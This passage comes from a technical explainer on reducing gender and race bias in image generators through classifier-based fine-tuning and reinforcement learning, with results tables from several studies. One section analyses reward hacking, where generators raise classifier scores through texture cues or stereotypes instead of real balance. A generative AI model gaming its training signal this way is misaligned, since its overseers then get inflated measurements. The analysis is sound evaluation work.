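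Error rates measured before training don't limit how wrong the score can become. The imaginary all-White generator scores 0.325 in an audit because CLIP labels only 6% of its faces Black, Asian or Indian. Training could make those mislabelled faces more common. If CLIP eventually assigned each of the five labels to an equal share of the generator's White faces, the measured score would be 1 and the true score would still be 0. This is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that a real generator has gone that far.

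A correction also goes out of date as the generator changes. Suppose the only categories are White and Latino, and the classifier labels 42% of White faces Latino but never mislabels a Latino face. For a generator that draws only White people, the measured Latino share is 42%, and the correction gives (0.42 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42) = 0, which is right. Now suppose training makes borderline faces more common, until the classifier labels 70% of the generator's White faces Latino. The old correction gives (0.70 − 0.42) ÷ 0.58, or 48% Latino, when the true share is still zero. To fix this, the researcher would need new human labels for images from the trained generator.

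### The shares after training

If training against CLIP favours faces near its boundary between White and Latino, the trained generator should produce many faces near that boundary. The table shows FairFace's labels for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after one training run by Onoda and colleagues. The last column is for Weak Guidance, which steers the original model as it generates each image, without any training.

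| Category | Before training | After training against CLIP | Weak Guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latino | 23.8% | 31.0% | 28.9% |
| White | 56.6% | 27.2% | 32.1% |
| Asian | 10.4% | 19.1% | 9.5% |
| Indian | 5.7% | 14.3% | 19.7% |
| Black | 3.4% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

After training, Latino was the largest category and Black the smallest, which fits the explanation but does not prove it. FairFace also makes errors, particularly on Latino faces. The Black share more than doubled, but the original model generated few Black people, so the low final share may reflect the low starting point. The Latino share rose less than the Asian and Indian shares. Weak Guidance also produced many Latino and few Black faces without any training against CLIP, so the pattern may come from the generator itself.

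Confusion between White and Latino faces cannot explain the whole improvement. By FairFace's labels, the Fairness Score in this run rose from 0.494 to 0.773. In the worst case, where every face FairFace labelled Latino was really White both before and after training, the score would still have risen from 0.24 to 0.52, because the combined share of Asian, Indian and Black faces more than doubled. This calculation assumes that FairFace's labels for those three categories are correct.

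In a different check, Onoda and colleagues kept only the images that CLIP, FairFace and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL all labelled the same way. On those images the score rose from 0.284 to an average of 0.695 over three runs, so the gain is unlikely to come only from images the labellers disagree on. But the three labellers seldom agree on faces that FairFace labels Latino or Indian, so the check provides little evidence about those two categories. It also cannot detect a mistake that all three make.

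## How classifier scores become a training signal

A target distribution describes many images together, but training can only change the generator through individual images. Developers therefore need a rule that converts a batch's imbalance into a correction for each image. The rule affects how much each category's share changes, which faces change, and what happens to rare categories.

### One score for the whole batch

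The simplest rule gives every image in the batch the same score. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, used one for skin tone. With *K* categories, the score is

reward = −√(the sum, over all categories, of (share − 1/*K*)²).

A perfectly balanced batch scores 0, and a batch of 15 men and 5 women scores −0.354. All 20 images receive that same score, whether they show men or women, so the batch alone doesn't show which images should become more common. The generator can learn only from comparisons with other batches that happened to be more balanced. This can work, and Zhang and colleagues report more diverse images after training, but it uses little of the information in the classifier's labels. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026), which addresses image quality rather than demographics, rejects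 a shared score because it gives too little guidance.

A better rule is to leave out one image at a time and see how the batch's score changes. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) does this with a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. The same method works for the batch of 15 men and 5 women. Removing an image of a man raises the score slightly to −0.335, so each image of a man gets a credit of −0.019. Removing an image of a woman lowers the score to −0.409, so each image of a woman gets a credit of +0.056.

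### Direct fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues give each image its own target category and correct the image towards it. For gender, a training step starts with 24 images from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each shows a man or a woman. The program then draws 24 target labels at random from the target distribution. For equal shares, this amounts to tossing a coin 24 times. It pairs the labels with the images in the way that minimises

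the sum, over all images *i*, of |**p**<sub>i</sub> − **u**<sub>i</sub>|,

where **p**<sub>i</sub> is the list of probabilities for image *i*, and **u**<sub>i</sub> is its label, written as 1 for the target category and 0 for the other. This least-cost matching is known as optimal transport. With two categories it is simple. If a draw contains 11 "woman" labels, they go to the 11 images with the highest scores for "woman".

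The result depends on the draw, so the program averages over all possible draws. Each image's target is the category it receives most often, but the correction applies only if the image receives that category in at least 80% of draws. Suppose the classifier labels 18 of the 24 faces as men and 6 as women. The ten images with the highest scores for "woman" get "woman" as their target, the ten with the lowest get "man", and the four in between get no gender correction. The six faces labeled as women keep their label, and the four faces labeled as men that score highest for "woman" become candidates for change.

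Random draws allow for chance variation better than a fixed target of 12 men and 12 women. A perfectly balanced generator would often produce 10 or 14 women in a batch of 24, which a fixed target would count as an error. The matching also keeps the changes small by selecting the men whom the classifier already scores as most like women, but the labels for these borderline faces are the least reliable.

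The correction comes from the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the target category. If the target is "woman" and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. If the probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.1. Software can work backwards from the loss through the classifier to the pixels, and then to the generator's weights, to find which changes would reduce the loss.

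### Keeping the rest of the picture

Used alone, this loss would allow any change that raised the classifier's score, including a different pose, a different background or a distorted face. Shen and colleagues add two more terms:

total loss = gender or race loss + *λ*<sub>img</sub> × image loss + *λ*<sub>face</sub> × face loss.

The image loss compares each new picture with the one that the original generator makes from the same starting noise. It measures their similarity with CLIP and with DINO, a model trained on images without captions. The face loss compares the generated face with the most similar face in a collection of real photographs. It is larger when the two faces are less alike.

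The weight on the image loss depends on whether the picture needs to change. In the gender experiment, the weight is 8 when the original picture already falls in the target category. Otherwise it is 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 inside it, so the face can change more freely than the background. For pictures without a face, the method uses only the image loss. When a picture has several faces, the method corrects the largest one.

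### The adjusted gradient

Working backwards through the denoising steps was difficult. Each step starts from the output of the one before, so a change in the weights affects the final image directly at every step and indirectly through all the steps that follow. Computing the exact gradient requires multiplying these indirect effects together. For the early, noisy steps, the products grow exponentially and vary greatly from one run to the next. Shen and colleagues tested the exact gradient on the simple task of reproducing a fixed image, and the loss had not fallen after 1,000 training steps.

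Their adjusted gradient drops the indirect effects and gives every step equal weight:

adjusted gradient = −(the sum, over all steps *t*, of the gradient of the noise estimate at step *t*).

The calculation treats the partly denoised picture at each step as fixed and considers only how the model's weights affect the noise estimate for that picture. The result is no longer the true slope of the loss, but training with it reduced the loss effectively on the same test. Dropping the indirect effects was the essential change, and weighting the steps equally made training more stable.

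### Results of direct fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts for 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others, using separately trained classifiers. They measured gender bias as the gap between the shares of men and women, averaged over the test occupations. Training for gender alone reduced the gap from 0.67 (a split of about 83 to 17) to 0.23 (about 62 to 38), and training for gender and race together reduced it to 0.16. Some of the remaining gap is chance, because even a perfectly balanced generator would have an average gap of about 0.10 with 60 images per occupation.

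| Training target | Gender bias | Racial bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Gender and race together | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Racial bias here is the average gap between pairs of the four race categories. Training for one attribute did not help with the other, and training for race made the gender gap slightly larger. The joint run had the best results on both, but joint training may not be the only reason. Compared with the gender run, it also used a different classifier, larger batches and a lower confidence threshold, and it ran for 14,000 steps instead of 10,000.

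### How reinforcement learning uses a score

Direct fine-tuning requires a differentiable classifier and uses a lot of memory because it passes gradients back through the image-generation steps. Reinforcement learning needs only a number for each finished image, which can come from any source, including a count.

To do this, the generator has to make some random choices along the way. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally follows a fixed path from the starting static to the image, so Onoda and colleagues use a technique that adds randomness at each step without changing the overall distribution of images. The software can then calculate how probable each step was. After scoring the finished images, training makes the steps behind above-average images more probable and the steps behind below-average images less probable. The size of the change depends on the image's advantage:

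advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of rewards.

Two restraints keep the generator from changing too quickly. One limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, and the other, the KL penalty, penalises drift from the generator's original behaviour. Chen and colleagues call the KL penalty crucial for preventing a loss of image quality, but Onoda and colleagues found it made little difference in their race experiment. In single runs, FairFace's Fairness Score was 0.773 with the penalty and 0.792 without it, and image quality was about the same.

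### An early gender reward

An early use of classifier scores as a reward came from a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Diminishing Stereotype Bias in Image Generation Model using Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, Xin Chen and Foussereau (2024) trained Stable Diffusion on one prompt at a time. (Ruyi Chen, the lead author of *HoloFair*, is a different person.) The first reward they used was the classifier's probability that an image showed the underrepresented gender. The prompt "photo of the face of an electrical engineer" had produced mostly men, but after eight training steps every image showed a woman.

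The generator overshot because, under the first reward, an image of a woman earned the same amount whether women made up 3% of the batch or 49%. The second reward takes the balance into account. If *q* is the share of women in the batch, each image of the minority gender gets |*q* − 0.5| and each image of the majority gender gets −|*q* − 0.5|. With 15 men and 5 women, each image of a woman gets +0.25 and each image of a man gets −0.25. With 11 men and 9 women, the rewards shrink to +0.05 and −0.05.

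For the prompt "photo of the face of a mechanical engineer", the share of women rose from below 20% to close to half within about 12 steps. Eight of the 16 sample images after training showed women. These are small tests, and a generator trained on one prompt may behave differently on others. Chen and Foussereau also had the impression that faces became more gender-neutral during training, but did not measure this.

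### Rewards from counts

Fair-GRPO, the training method of Chen and colleagues, extends this idea to any number of categories. (GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares images made from the same prompt.) The generator makes *N* images for a prompt and the classifier labels them. If *n* images fall in a category, each of them gets the reward

log((*N* − *n*) ÷ *n*),

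minus the average of this quantity over all the categories. A tiny constant prevents division by zero, and Chen and colleagues limit the result to between −5 and +5.

In a batch of 20 images, 15 of men and 5 of women, each image of a man gets log(5/15), or about −1.10, and each image of a woman gets log(15/5), or about +1.10. The average over the two categories is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. If the batch has ten of each, every image gets zero.

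The results are less intuitive with more than two categories. Suppose the 20 faces are 12 White, 4 Asian, 2 Others, 1 Black and 1 Indian. An equal split would be 4 of each.

| Category | Images | log((20 − *n*) ÷ *n*) | After subtracting the average | log(4 ÷ *n*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 12 | −0.41 | −2.22 | −1.10 |
| Asian | 4 | 1.39 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Others | 2 | 2.20 | +0.38 | +0.69 |
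| Black | 1 | 2.94 | +1.13 | +1.39 |
| Indian | 1 | 2.94 | +1.13 | +1.39 |

The Asian category is exactly at its target, but its reward is −0.43 because the formula compares each category with the average of the five, and the very rare categories pull that average up. The last column shows Chen and colleagues' variant for unequal targets, which compares each count with its own target and gives the Asian faces a reward of zero.

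Training can make images with a negative reward more common because it uses the advantage, which Chen and colleagues calculate by subtracting a running average of past rewards for the same prompt from each image's reward. The average reward of the 20 images is −1.27, since 12 of them have the large White penalty. If the running average is also about −1.27, the Asian faces have rewards above it, and training makes them more common even though they are already at their target. As the White share falls, the running average rises and this effect should weaken.

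Onoda and colleagues tested a version that calculates the average and standard deviation from the current batch of 16 images. With two categories, dividing by this standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. A split of 12 men and 4 women gives advantages of −0.58 for men and +1.73 for women, and a split of 9 and 7 gives −0.88 and +1.13. A small imbalance that arises by chance therefore leads to a correction about as strong as a large one.

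### Results of count-based training

Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 10,000 neutral prompts, with 20 images per prompt and equally weighted rewards for gender, age and race. Their main measure, the Multi-attribute, Group-wise Bias Index (MGBI), runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that the categories are more evenly represented. It combines the result for neutral prompts with a near-worst-case result for prompts containing one of nine descriptors, such as "successful" or "aggressive". Training raised the MGBI from 0.521 to 0.677, and from 0.655 to 0.788 on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. SpaFreq, the classifier that supplied the rewards, also labeled the images in these tests.

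Training with a single reward also raised the index for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to 0.630 with gender alone, 0.591 with race alone and 0.581 with age alone. Measures of image quality and fit to the prompt hardly changed in the full run.

### Rewards for coverage

Onoda and colleagues replaced the counts with a reward for coverage, meaning how well a set of images includes at least one good example of each category. For a set of *k* images, the coverage score is

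the sum, over all categories, of the highest score that any image in the set has for that category.

The calculation picks the highest-scoring image for each category before adding up the scores, so different images can count for different categories. If it first added up each image's scores over all the categories, every image would get the same total, because each image's CLIP scores always add up to 1.

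An image's credit is how much the coverage score would fall without it. Suppose the two highest Black scores in a set are 0.7 and 0.4. The highest-scoring image gets a credit of 0.3 for that category, and the others get none. In a set with several clearly White faces, the image with the highest White score gets very little credit for that category because another scores almost as high.

If each image belongs to exactly one category, the coverage score is the number of different categories in the set. A category with probability *q* appears at least once among *k* images with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>k</sup>. The benefit of making that category slightly more likely is the slope of this expression:

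gain = *k*(1 − *q*)<sup>k−1</sup>.

With *k* = 5, the gain for a category at 3% is 5 × 0.97⁴, or about 4.4. The gain for a category at 57% is 5 × 0.43⁴, or about 0.17. Shifting probability from the common category to the rare one therefore raises expected coverage until the two are equal. When *k* = 1, the gain is 1 for every category, so there is no push towards balance.

These two percentages are close to the Black and White shares in the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. If every prompt had that model's overall shares, five images would cover about 2.6 of the five race categories on average, compared with about 3.4 if the shares were equal.

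The generator makes 16 images per prompt, and the program compares each with every group of four others. It averages the improvements, subtracts a similar average for the remaining images, and rescales the results so that every category has the same spread. The image's advantage is the sum over the five categories, and the rest of the training is the same as in other reinforcement learning. Onoda and colleagues call the method MultiMaxPO.

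The first test of the method was a simulation with nine artificial categories and no images. The rarest category rose from 1% to 11%, an equal share, but training with *k* = 1 did not change the balance.

### Coverage compared with counts

Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a count-based reward and, separately, with a coverage reward, using the same prompts, number of images and CLIP scores. The Fairness Score for race on occupation prompts, based on FairFace's labels, was 0.494 for the original model, 0.561 after count-based training and 0.771 after coverage training. The last two figures are averages over three runs.

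This compares the two rules fairly, but it does not test Fair-GRPO as Chen and colleagues ran it. They used their own classifier and also included age and gender rewards. CLIP may also be an especially poor source of counts, because it labels many White faces as Latino and a count treats each of those labels as certain.

Onoda and colleagues suggest that counts lose information. A face with a Latino score of 0.45 and a White score of 0.50 counts only as White, and an empty category contributes nothing. But they tried two rewards that kept the full scores without the best-in-set rule, and neither did better than ordinary counts. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from rewarding the best example of each category, rather than from keeping the full scores alone.

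The score of 0.771 describes all 200 occupations together, and individual occupations are less balanced. After coverage training, only 19% of prompts produced all five race labels in 16 images, up from 9%. If every occupation had the same share of each label as the total, this figure would be about 65%. Many occupations must therefore still lean towards particular groups, and these differences partly cancel out in the total. A user who asks for several pictures of an ecologist sees only the mix for that prompt.

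### Categories the generator never draws

Reinforcement learning can only make the kinds of image a model already generates more or less common. If no image in a batch looks Black, the count formula gives the Black category a very high reward, but no image receives it. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that their method also cannot create a category that the original model never generates.

Even a category that the generator does produce is often missing from a small batch, as with the 3.4% Black share in batches of 16. Coverage training still gets a signal when counts provide none, because one image always has the highest Black score, even if that score is low. But the signal can be misleading. Rescaling gives every category the same spread, so an image with a Black score of 0.02 can get substantial credit if all the others score 0.01, and that difference may have nothing to do with how viewers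 would see the faces.

Direct fine-tuning does not need an example of the missing category. The matching step assigns some images to that category, and the classifier's gradient gives the pixel changes that would raise their score. In principle, this could introduce a category that the generator never produces, but all the information about what that category looks like would come from the classifier.

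### When the correction does not transfer

Developers train on a limited set of prompts and hope that the correction applies to others. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, it only partly did. Joint training cut racial bias from 0.42 to 0.09 on prompts that followed the training template, "a photo of the face of a [occupation]". On 40 more varied prompts taken from image captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", racial bias fell from 0.39 to 0.30.

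Onoda and colleagues found a similar drop when they reworded their test prompts. The table gives FairFace's Fairness Scores for race on the same 200 occupations. The first row shows averages over three runs for the two trained models, and the others show single runs.

| Test prompt | Original model | Trained with counts | Trained for coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person | 0.494 | 0.561 | 0.771 |
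| a portrait of a [occupation] | 0.458 | 0.514 | 0.571 |
| a professional headshot of a [occupation] | 0.332 | 0.366 | 0.448 |
| a candid photo of a [occupation] at work | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.667 |

The first prompt closely resembles the training prompts, which begin "a photo of the face of a person". Coverage training improved the score by 0.28 on that prompt but by only about 0.11 on each of the other prompts. The trained model was still less balanced on "professional headshot" prompts than the original model was on the first prompt.

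Average balance can also improve while balance worsens for some prompts. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium became more balanced overall, but its gender balance worsened for "successful" and "professional". They measure balance by entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone is in one category. For "successful", entropy fell from 0.402 to 0.307, which means the smaller gender's share fell from about 8% to 5.5%. For "professional", entropy fell from 0.837 to 0.742, and the share from about 27% to 21%.

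Other descriptors improved considerably. For "aggressive", the less common gender's share rose from about 0.5% to 9%. Racial balance improved for all nine descriptors, but age balance worsened for five. Most of these declines don't show up in MGBI because it depends on a few overall scores that each combine gender, age and race.

Training can also upset a gender balance that already exists. By CLIP's labels, the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a gender Fairness Score of 0.986 on occupation prompts, which is almost an even split. After Onoda and colleagues trained it for gender balance with counts on neutral prompts, the score on occupation prompts fell to 0.746, or a split of about 63 to 37. By FairFace's labels, the score fell from 0.823 to 0.600. Coverage training caused a smaller drop, to 0.935 by CLIP's labels.

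The experiment with FLUX.1-dev suggests a reason. Before training, the model generated mostly women for the neutral prompts (91%) but mostly men for the occupations (65%), so training on the neutral prompts led it to generate more men. This improved results on the neutral prompts, where coverage training raised the share of 16-image batches containing both genders from 48% to 62%. But it didn't help with the occupations, where the share of men stayed at 65% after coverage training and rose to 71% after count-based training.

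CLIP and FairFace almost always agree on gender for this model's images, so the labels do not explain why the gender correction did not carry over from neutral prompts to occupations. When Onoda and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts about occupations that were not in the test, FairFace's gender score on the test occupations rose from 0.705 to 0.795 with coverage training and to 0.762 with counts. The race correction carried over from neutral prompts, probably because the model produces too many White faces for both kinds of prompt.

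## How generators learn to satisfy the classifier

Suppose a generator draws a man for the prompt "a photo of the face of an electrician", and training then pushes up the classifier's score for "woman". The score can rise in three ways. The generator may draw someone whom viewers would take to be a woman, which is the intended change. It may draw the same man with a classifier-specific cue, such as a slightly different skin texture, that changes the classifier's label but not the viewers' impression. Or it may draw a woman with long hair, heavy make-up and soft lighting, because pictures like that get the highest scores. Viewers would then agree with the label, but the generator would have met its target by drawing a stereotype.

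A single picture can combine these changes. Classifier-specific cues make the output measure as more balanced than it would look to viewers. Stereotyped cues keep the measurement correct, since the classifier is supposed to measure perceived gender, but they make the women in the output less varied.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect stand-in for a goal in a way that worsens performance on the real goal. A generator that learns classifier-specific cues can do less harm. If a third of the people newly labelled as women still look like men, the measured gain in gender balance is too large, but the real balance has still improved. Most of the evidence on demographic training concerns this milder problem.

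### Why gradients favour classifier-specific cues

A classifier's gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the score. Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. For small changes to a given picture, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of those numbers. If every number moves by a small amount ε in the helpful direction, then

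change in score = ε × (the sum of |*w*<sub>i</sub>| over all the numbers),

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight on number *i*. Suppose the weights average 0.002 in size and ε is 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is two or three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The score then changes by 3.0. If the score is the log-odds of "woman", the probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.69, and few viewers would see any difference. The figures are invented, but pictures altered in this way, known as adversarial examples, do fool ordinary image classifiers.

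Turning a picture of a man into one of a woman takes coordinated changes to the jaw, brow, hair and many other features. The gradient measures only how small changes to the current picture affect the classifier's score, and the first small changes towards a different face may raise that score less than a change of texture does.

In 2018 the biometrics researchers Vahid Mirjalili, Sebastian Raschka and Arun Ross used this effect on purpose to protect privacy. They trained networks to alter face photographs so that gender classifiers mislabelled them, while face-recognition software could still match each photograph to the right person. An alteration that causes one gender classifier to mislabel a face may not work on another, so they trained a set of networks that each altered the face differently.

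An image generator has less freedom than those networks because it starts from static rather than from a finished photograph. The same weights must also produce every picture, so training cannot store a separate pattern of pixel changes for each one. Training can still give the generator a general tendency, such as giving some faces a certain skin texture.

The adjusted gradient that Shen and colleagues use may strengthen this tendency. It ignores the effect of early denoising steps on later ones, but the generator probably produces a different person by making an early change that later steps build on. Comparing several kinds of gradient could test this conjecture.

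Reinforcement learning does not use the classifier's gradient, so a pattern of tiny pixel changes that raises the classifier's score would have to appear by chance before training could reinforce it. Zhang and colleagues, who trained a generator with the shared skin-tone reward, hypothesised that, for this reason, methods with access to the gradient are easier to exploit.

But a generator trained with reinforcement learning can still exploit its reward. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B, a model that generates images from text, on several rewards unrelated to demographics. One predicted human preferences, one detected objects and one checked whether the image matched the prompt. Training on each reward produced images with visible faults, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The preference reward also led to over-saturated colours.

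### Fine texture as a cue for gender

A classifier-specific cue has to be something the classifier responds to, and fine texture is a good candidate. When Chen and colleagues gave SpaFreq its second version of each picture, which brings out edges and texture, its gender accuracy on generated portraits rose from 91.2% to 96.8%, eliminating nearly two-thirds of the errors. A learned weighting of the two versions raised accuracy to 97.9%.

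The second version also includes broad areas of light and shade, so fine texture may not explain the whole result. Still, the result suggests that texture contains a good deal of information about the gender label. This information helps the classifier label pictures from ordinary generators, but during training it also means the generator can change the label by changing the skin.

Which cues can affect the score also depends on how much of the picture the classifier receives. Shen and colleagues crop each picture to the face, so a dress or an office background cannot affect the score directly. Onoda and colleagues use CLIP to score the whole picture, so clothing, setting and lighting can all contribute.

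### Faces whose labels contradict their appearance

The most direct evidence of classifier-specific cues comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for gender balance. In the table, the U-Net is the denoising network, and a lower gender bias means a smaller gap between the shares of men and women. The last two columns compare each new picture with the one the original model makes from the same starting noise, and a value of 1 means the comparison model detects no difference.

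| Part trained | Gender bias | Similarity by CLIP | Similarity by DINO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.67 | – | – |
| Five artificial words before the prompt | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Training the U-Net gave almost the same measured balance as training the text encoder, but the pictures stayed much closer to the originals. The U-Net may have made more precise changes, turning men into women while leaving the clothes and background alone. Or it may have changed many of the classifier's labels without changing the people very much.

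The pictures support the second explanation in at least some cases. The lead author marked generated faces whose predicted gender did not match his own perception. After U-Net training, the classifier confidently labelled some faces as one gender although they looked like the other. Other examples had damaged skin texture. Shen and colleagues describe the mismatches as overfitting, and warn that the U-Net may learn to signal gender by manipulating "low-level pixels".

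These examples show that the problem occurs, but they rest on one person's judgement of a selection of pictures, so how often it occurs and how much it affects the measured bias are unknown. Training both parts gave the lowest bias in the table, 0.17, but the team recommends training the text encoder or the artificial words instead, because they gave the appearance of the pictures priority over the lowest score.

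### When a second classifier is a weak check

The bias figures in that table come from classifiers that Shen and colleagues trained separately for evaluation. By those figures, training the U-Net was as good as training the text encoder, and training both was better. The figures did not reveal the mismatches that a person could see.

Similar training data could explain this. The gender classifier used in training learned from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, while the race classifier and the joint classifier learned from FairFace. Suppose an evaluation classifier learns from the same photographs and labels, and most of the women in those photographs wear make-up that smooths their skin. Both classifiers could then learn to treat smooth skin as a sign of a woman, even if they have different weights.

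A second classifier can rule out cues that depend on the exact weights of the first, but it is less likely to catch cues that come from data the two classifiers share. It helps more if it was trained on different pictures, labeled by different people, and processes images differently.

The face loss in the same experiments has a related weakness because its real faces also come from CelebA and FairFace. It should discourage gross distortions, but probably not a texture common among the women in those photographs.

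Chen and colleagues' check is even weaker. They report that the training reward and their fairness index, MGBI, rose together, and they take this as evidence that they avoided reward hacking. But SpaFreq supplies the labels for both, so both would also rise if the generator learned to fool SpaFreq. The test prompts differed from the training prompts, so the result does show that the change carried over to new wording.

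SpaFreq's image-quality results are also inconclusive. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FID fell from 143 to 135. FID measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better. The real images were the photographs in SpaFreq's training data, which the team had chosen for demographic balance. A generator could therefore lower its FID by producing a more balanced mix of people, without making any face more realistic.

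### A training score that keeps rising

Onoda and colleagues tested with classifiers that were not used in the reward, so their results can reveal a gap between the training score and other measurements. The clearest sign of a gap comes from an experiment with the set size *k*, the number of images rewarded together for covering the five race categories. Each row of the table gives the Fairness Scores from a single run.

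| Set size *k* | Qwen2.5-VL (held out) | FairFace (held out) | CLIP (used in training) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.517 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.683 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.664 |
| 7 | 0.635 | 0.759 | 0.683 |
| 13 | 0.629 | 0.759 | 0.703 |

All three scores rise steeply up to *k* = 5. From there to *k* = 13, the CLIP score rises another 0.039, while the two held-out scores fall by 0.013 and 0.014. Reward over-optimization would produce this pattern, but the held-out scores varied by about the same amount when the team repeated the *k* = 5 run with different random seeds. It is safer to conclude that the held-out scores stopped improving while the training score continued to rise.

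Classifier-specific cues could explain the divergence, but so could a difference in how CLIP and FairFace label faces. CLIP labels many White faces as Latino, so equal shares by CLIP's labels are not equal shares by FairFace's. As the generator gets closer to balance by CLIP's labels, it may have to move away from balance by FairFace's, even if every face looks natural.

Onoda and colleagues chose *k* = 5 for their main experiments because it is the smallest set size that can include all five categories. They did not increase *k* to the value with the highest reward.

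### Evidence that much of the improvement is real

The results look much better at *k* = 5, where the CLIP score rose less than either of the other two on both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. If the generator had mainly learned cues specific to CLIP, the CLIP score should have risen much more than the others.

| Generator | Labeller | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
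| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP (used in training) | 0.423 | 0.659 | 0.236 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.286 | 0.644 | 0.358 |
| | FairFace | 0.494 | 0.771 | 0.277 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP (used in training) | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.142 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.117 | 0.287 | 0.170 |
| | FairFace | 0.387 | 0.581 | 0.194 |

The sizes of these gains are not strictly comparable, because a labeller that makes many errors can understate a real change. But tiny pixel patterns that affect only CLIP are unlikely to explain gains under all three labellers on two generators. The results for reworded prompts also suggest that the gains are not specific to CLIP. For "a candid photo of a [occupation] at work", the CLIP score rose by only 0.03, while the Qwen2.5-VL score rose by 0.155 and the FairFace score by 0.109.

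The held-out evaluators are reasonably but not completely independent of the training classifier. The team chose CLIP's race phrases by testing them on FairFace photographs, so the reward depends slightly on FairFace's labels. This link is much weaker than if two classifiers had been trained on the same collection, since CLIP learned from pictures with text. The team did not use Qwen2.5-VL to choose the phrases, and its score improved the most on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

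Agreement between the labellers also rose during training. If the generator had fooled only CLIP, agreement should have fallen, because CLIP would have assigned new labels that the others did not. Part of the rise may come from how Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most faces have the same label. Once the labels are more evenly spread, kappa can rise even if the labellers match on the same fraction of images.

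As with race alone, the improvement for the ten combinations of race and gender remains when only images that all three classifiers label the same way are counted. The Fairness Score on those images rose from 0.376 to 0.771. To produce this result, a cue specific to one classifier would also have to work on the other two, which are quite different models.

In one run, there was no sign that faces were breaking down, as the share of pictures in which the software found no face fell from 4.4% to 1.4%. But that share rose to 10.7% in a run with *k* = 1, which scores each image on its own. FairFace's score leaves out pictures without a detected face, so a generator could spoil some faces without lowering that score.

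Onoda and colleagues also trained the image-making network and left the text encoder alone, yet their results look better than those of Shen and colleagues. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning did not give the generator access to CLIP's gradient. Another is that CLIP scored rougher pictures in training than in the tests, so a delicate pattern that worked on the rough pictures might not survive in the finished ones.

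The standard image-quality scores add little to this evidence. All three that the team reports stayed level or improved slightly after training, but they all depend on CLIP, so they may share some of the reward's weaknesses. PickScore is a version of CLIP that its developers retrained on human preferences, the aesthetic score uses CLIP's description of the image, and the third is CLIP's own measure of how well the image fits the prompt. Hong and colleagues also found that an aesthetic score of this type was poor at detecting visible faults. Across 202 pairs of one faulty and one faultless image, it gave the faultless image the higher score only 84 times, fewer than the 101 expected by chance.

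Onoda and colleagues did not have people judge the faces, and they acknowledge that over-optimization remains possible. Their results make it unlikely that classifier-specific cues explain most of the improvement, but don't rule out stereotypes as an explanation, because people and several independent classifiers would all label a stereotyped picture the same way.

### Changes towards a stereotype

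Some rewards encourage stereotypes more than others. A count-based reward treats every face labelled "woman" alike, whether the classifier scores it 0.55 or 0.95, so it gives no extra credit for making a woman look more typically feminine. Such a reward favours faces just across the boundary from the common category, which viewers may find ambiguous.

A coverage reward gives the best image for "woman" more credit the further its score exceeds the next best image's. The cross-entropy loss in direct fine-tuning has a similar effect, falling from 0.36 to 0.05 as the score rises from 0.70 to 0.95. Both keep pushing the score up after most viewers would already see a woman, and the generator can respond by drawing the most typical examples of each category.

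*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable problem with rewards for image quality. The highest score that a good picture can reach differs between prompts, but training usually aims for the same high score on all of them. Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue that this encourages shortcuts for some prompts. Classifier scores also vary between real people, and many women would get only a moderate score for "woman". If training pushes every face toward a near-certain score, women with short hair or strong jaws become less common in the output.

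The classifier's training data can make this worse. Chen and colleagues made some of SpaFreq's training images by prompting image generators for people of a given race, age and gender, such as a middle-aged Asian man. Those generators may exaggerate the features they associate with each group. SpaFreq could learn the exaggerated features as signs of the category and then reward another generator for producing them. CLIP may have a similar problem if people mention someone's ethnicity in a caption mainly when the clothing or setting draws attention to it.

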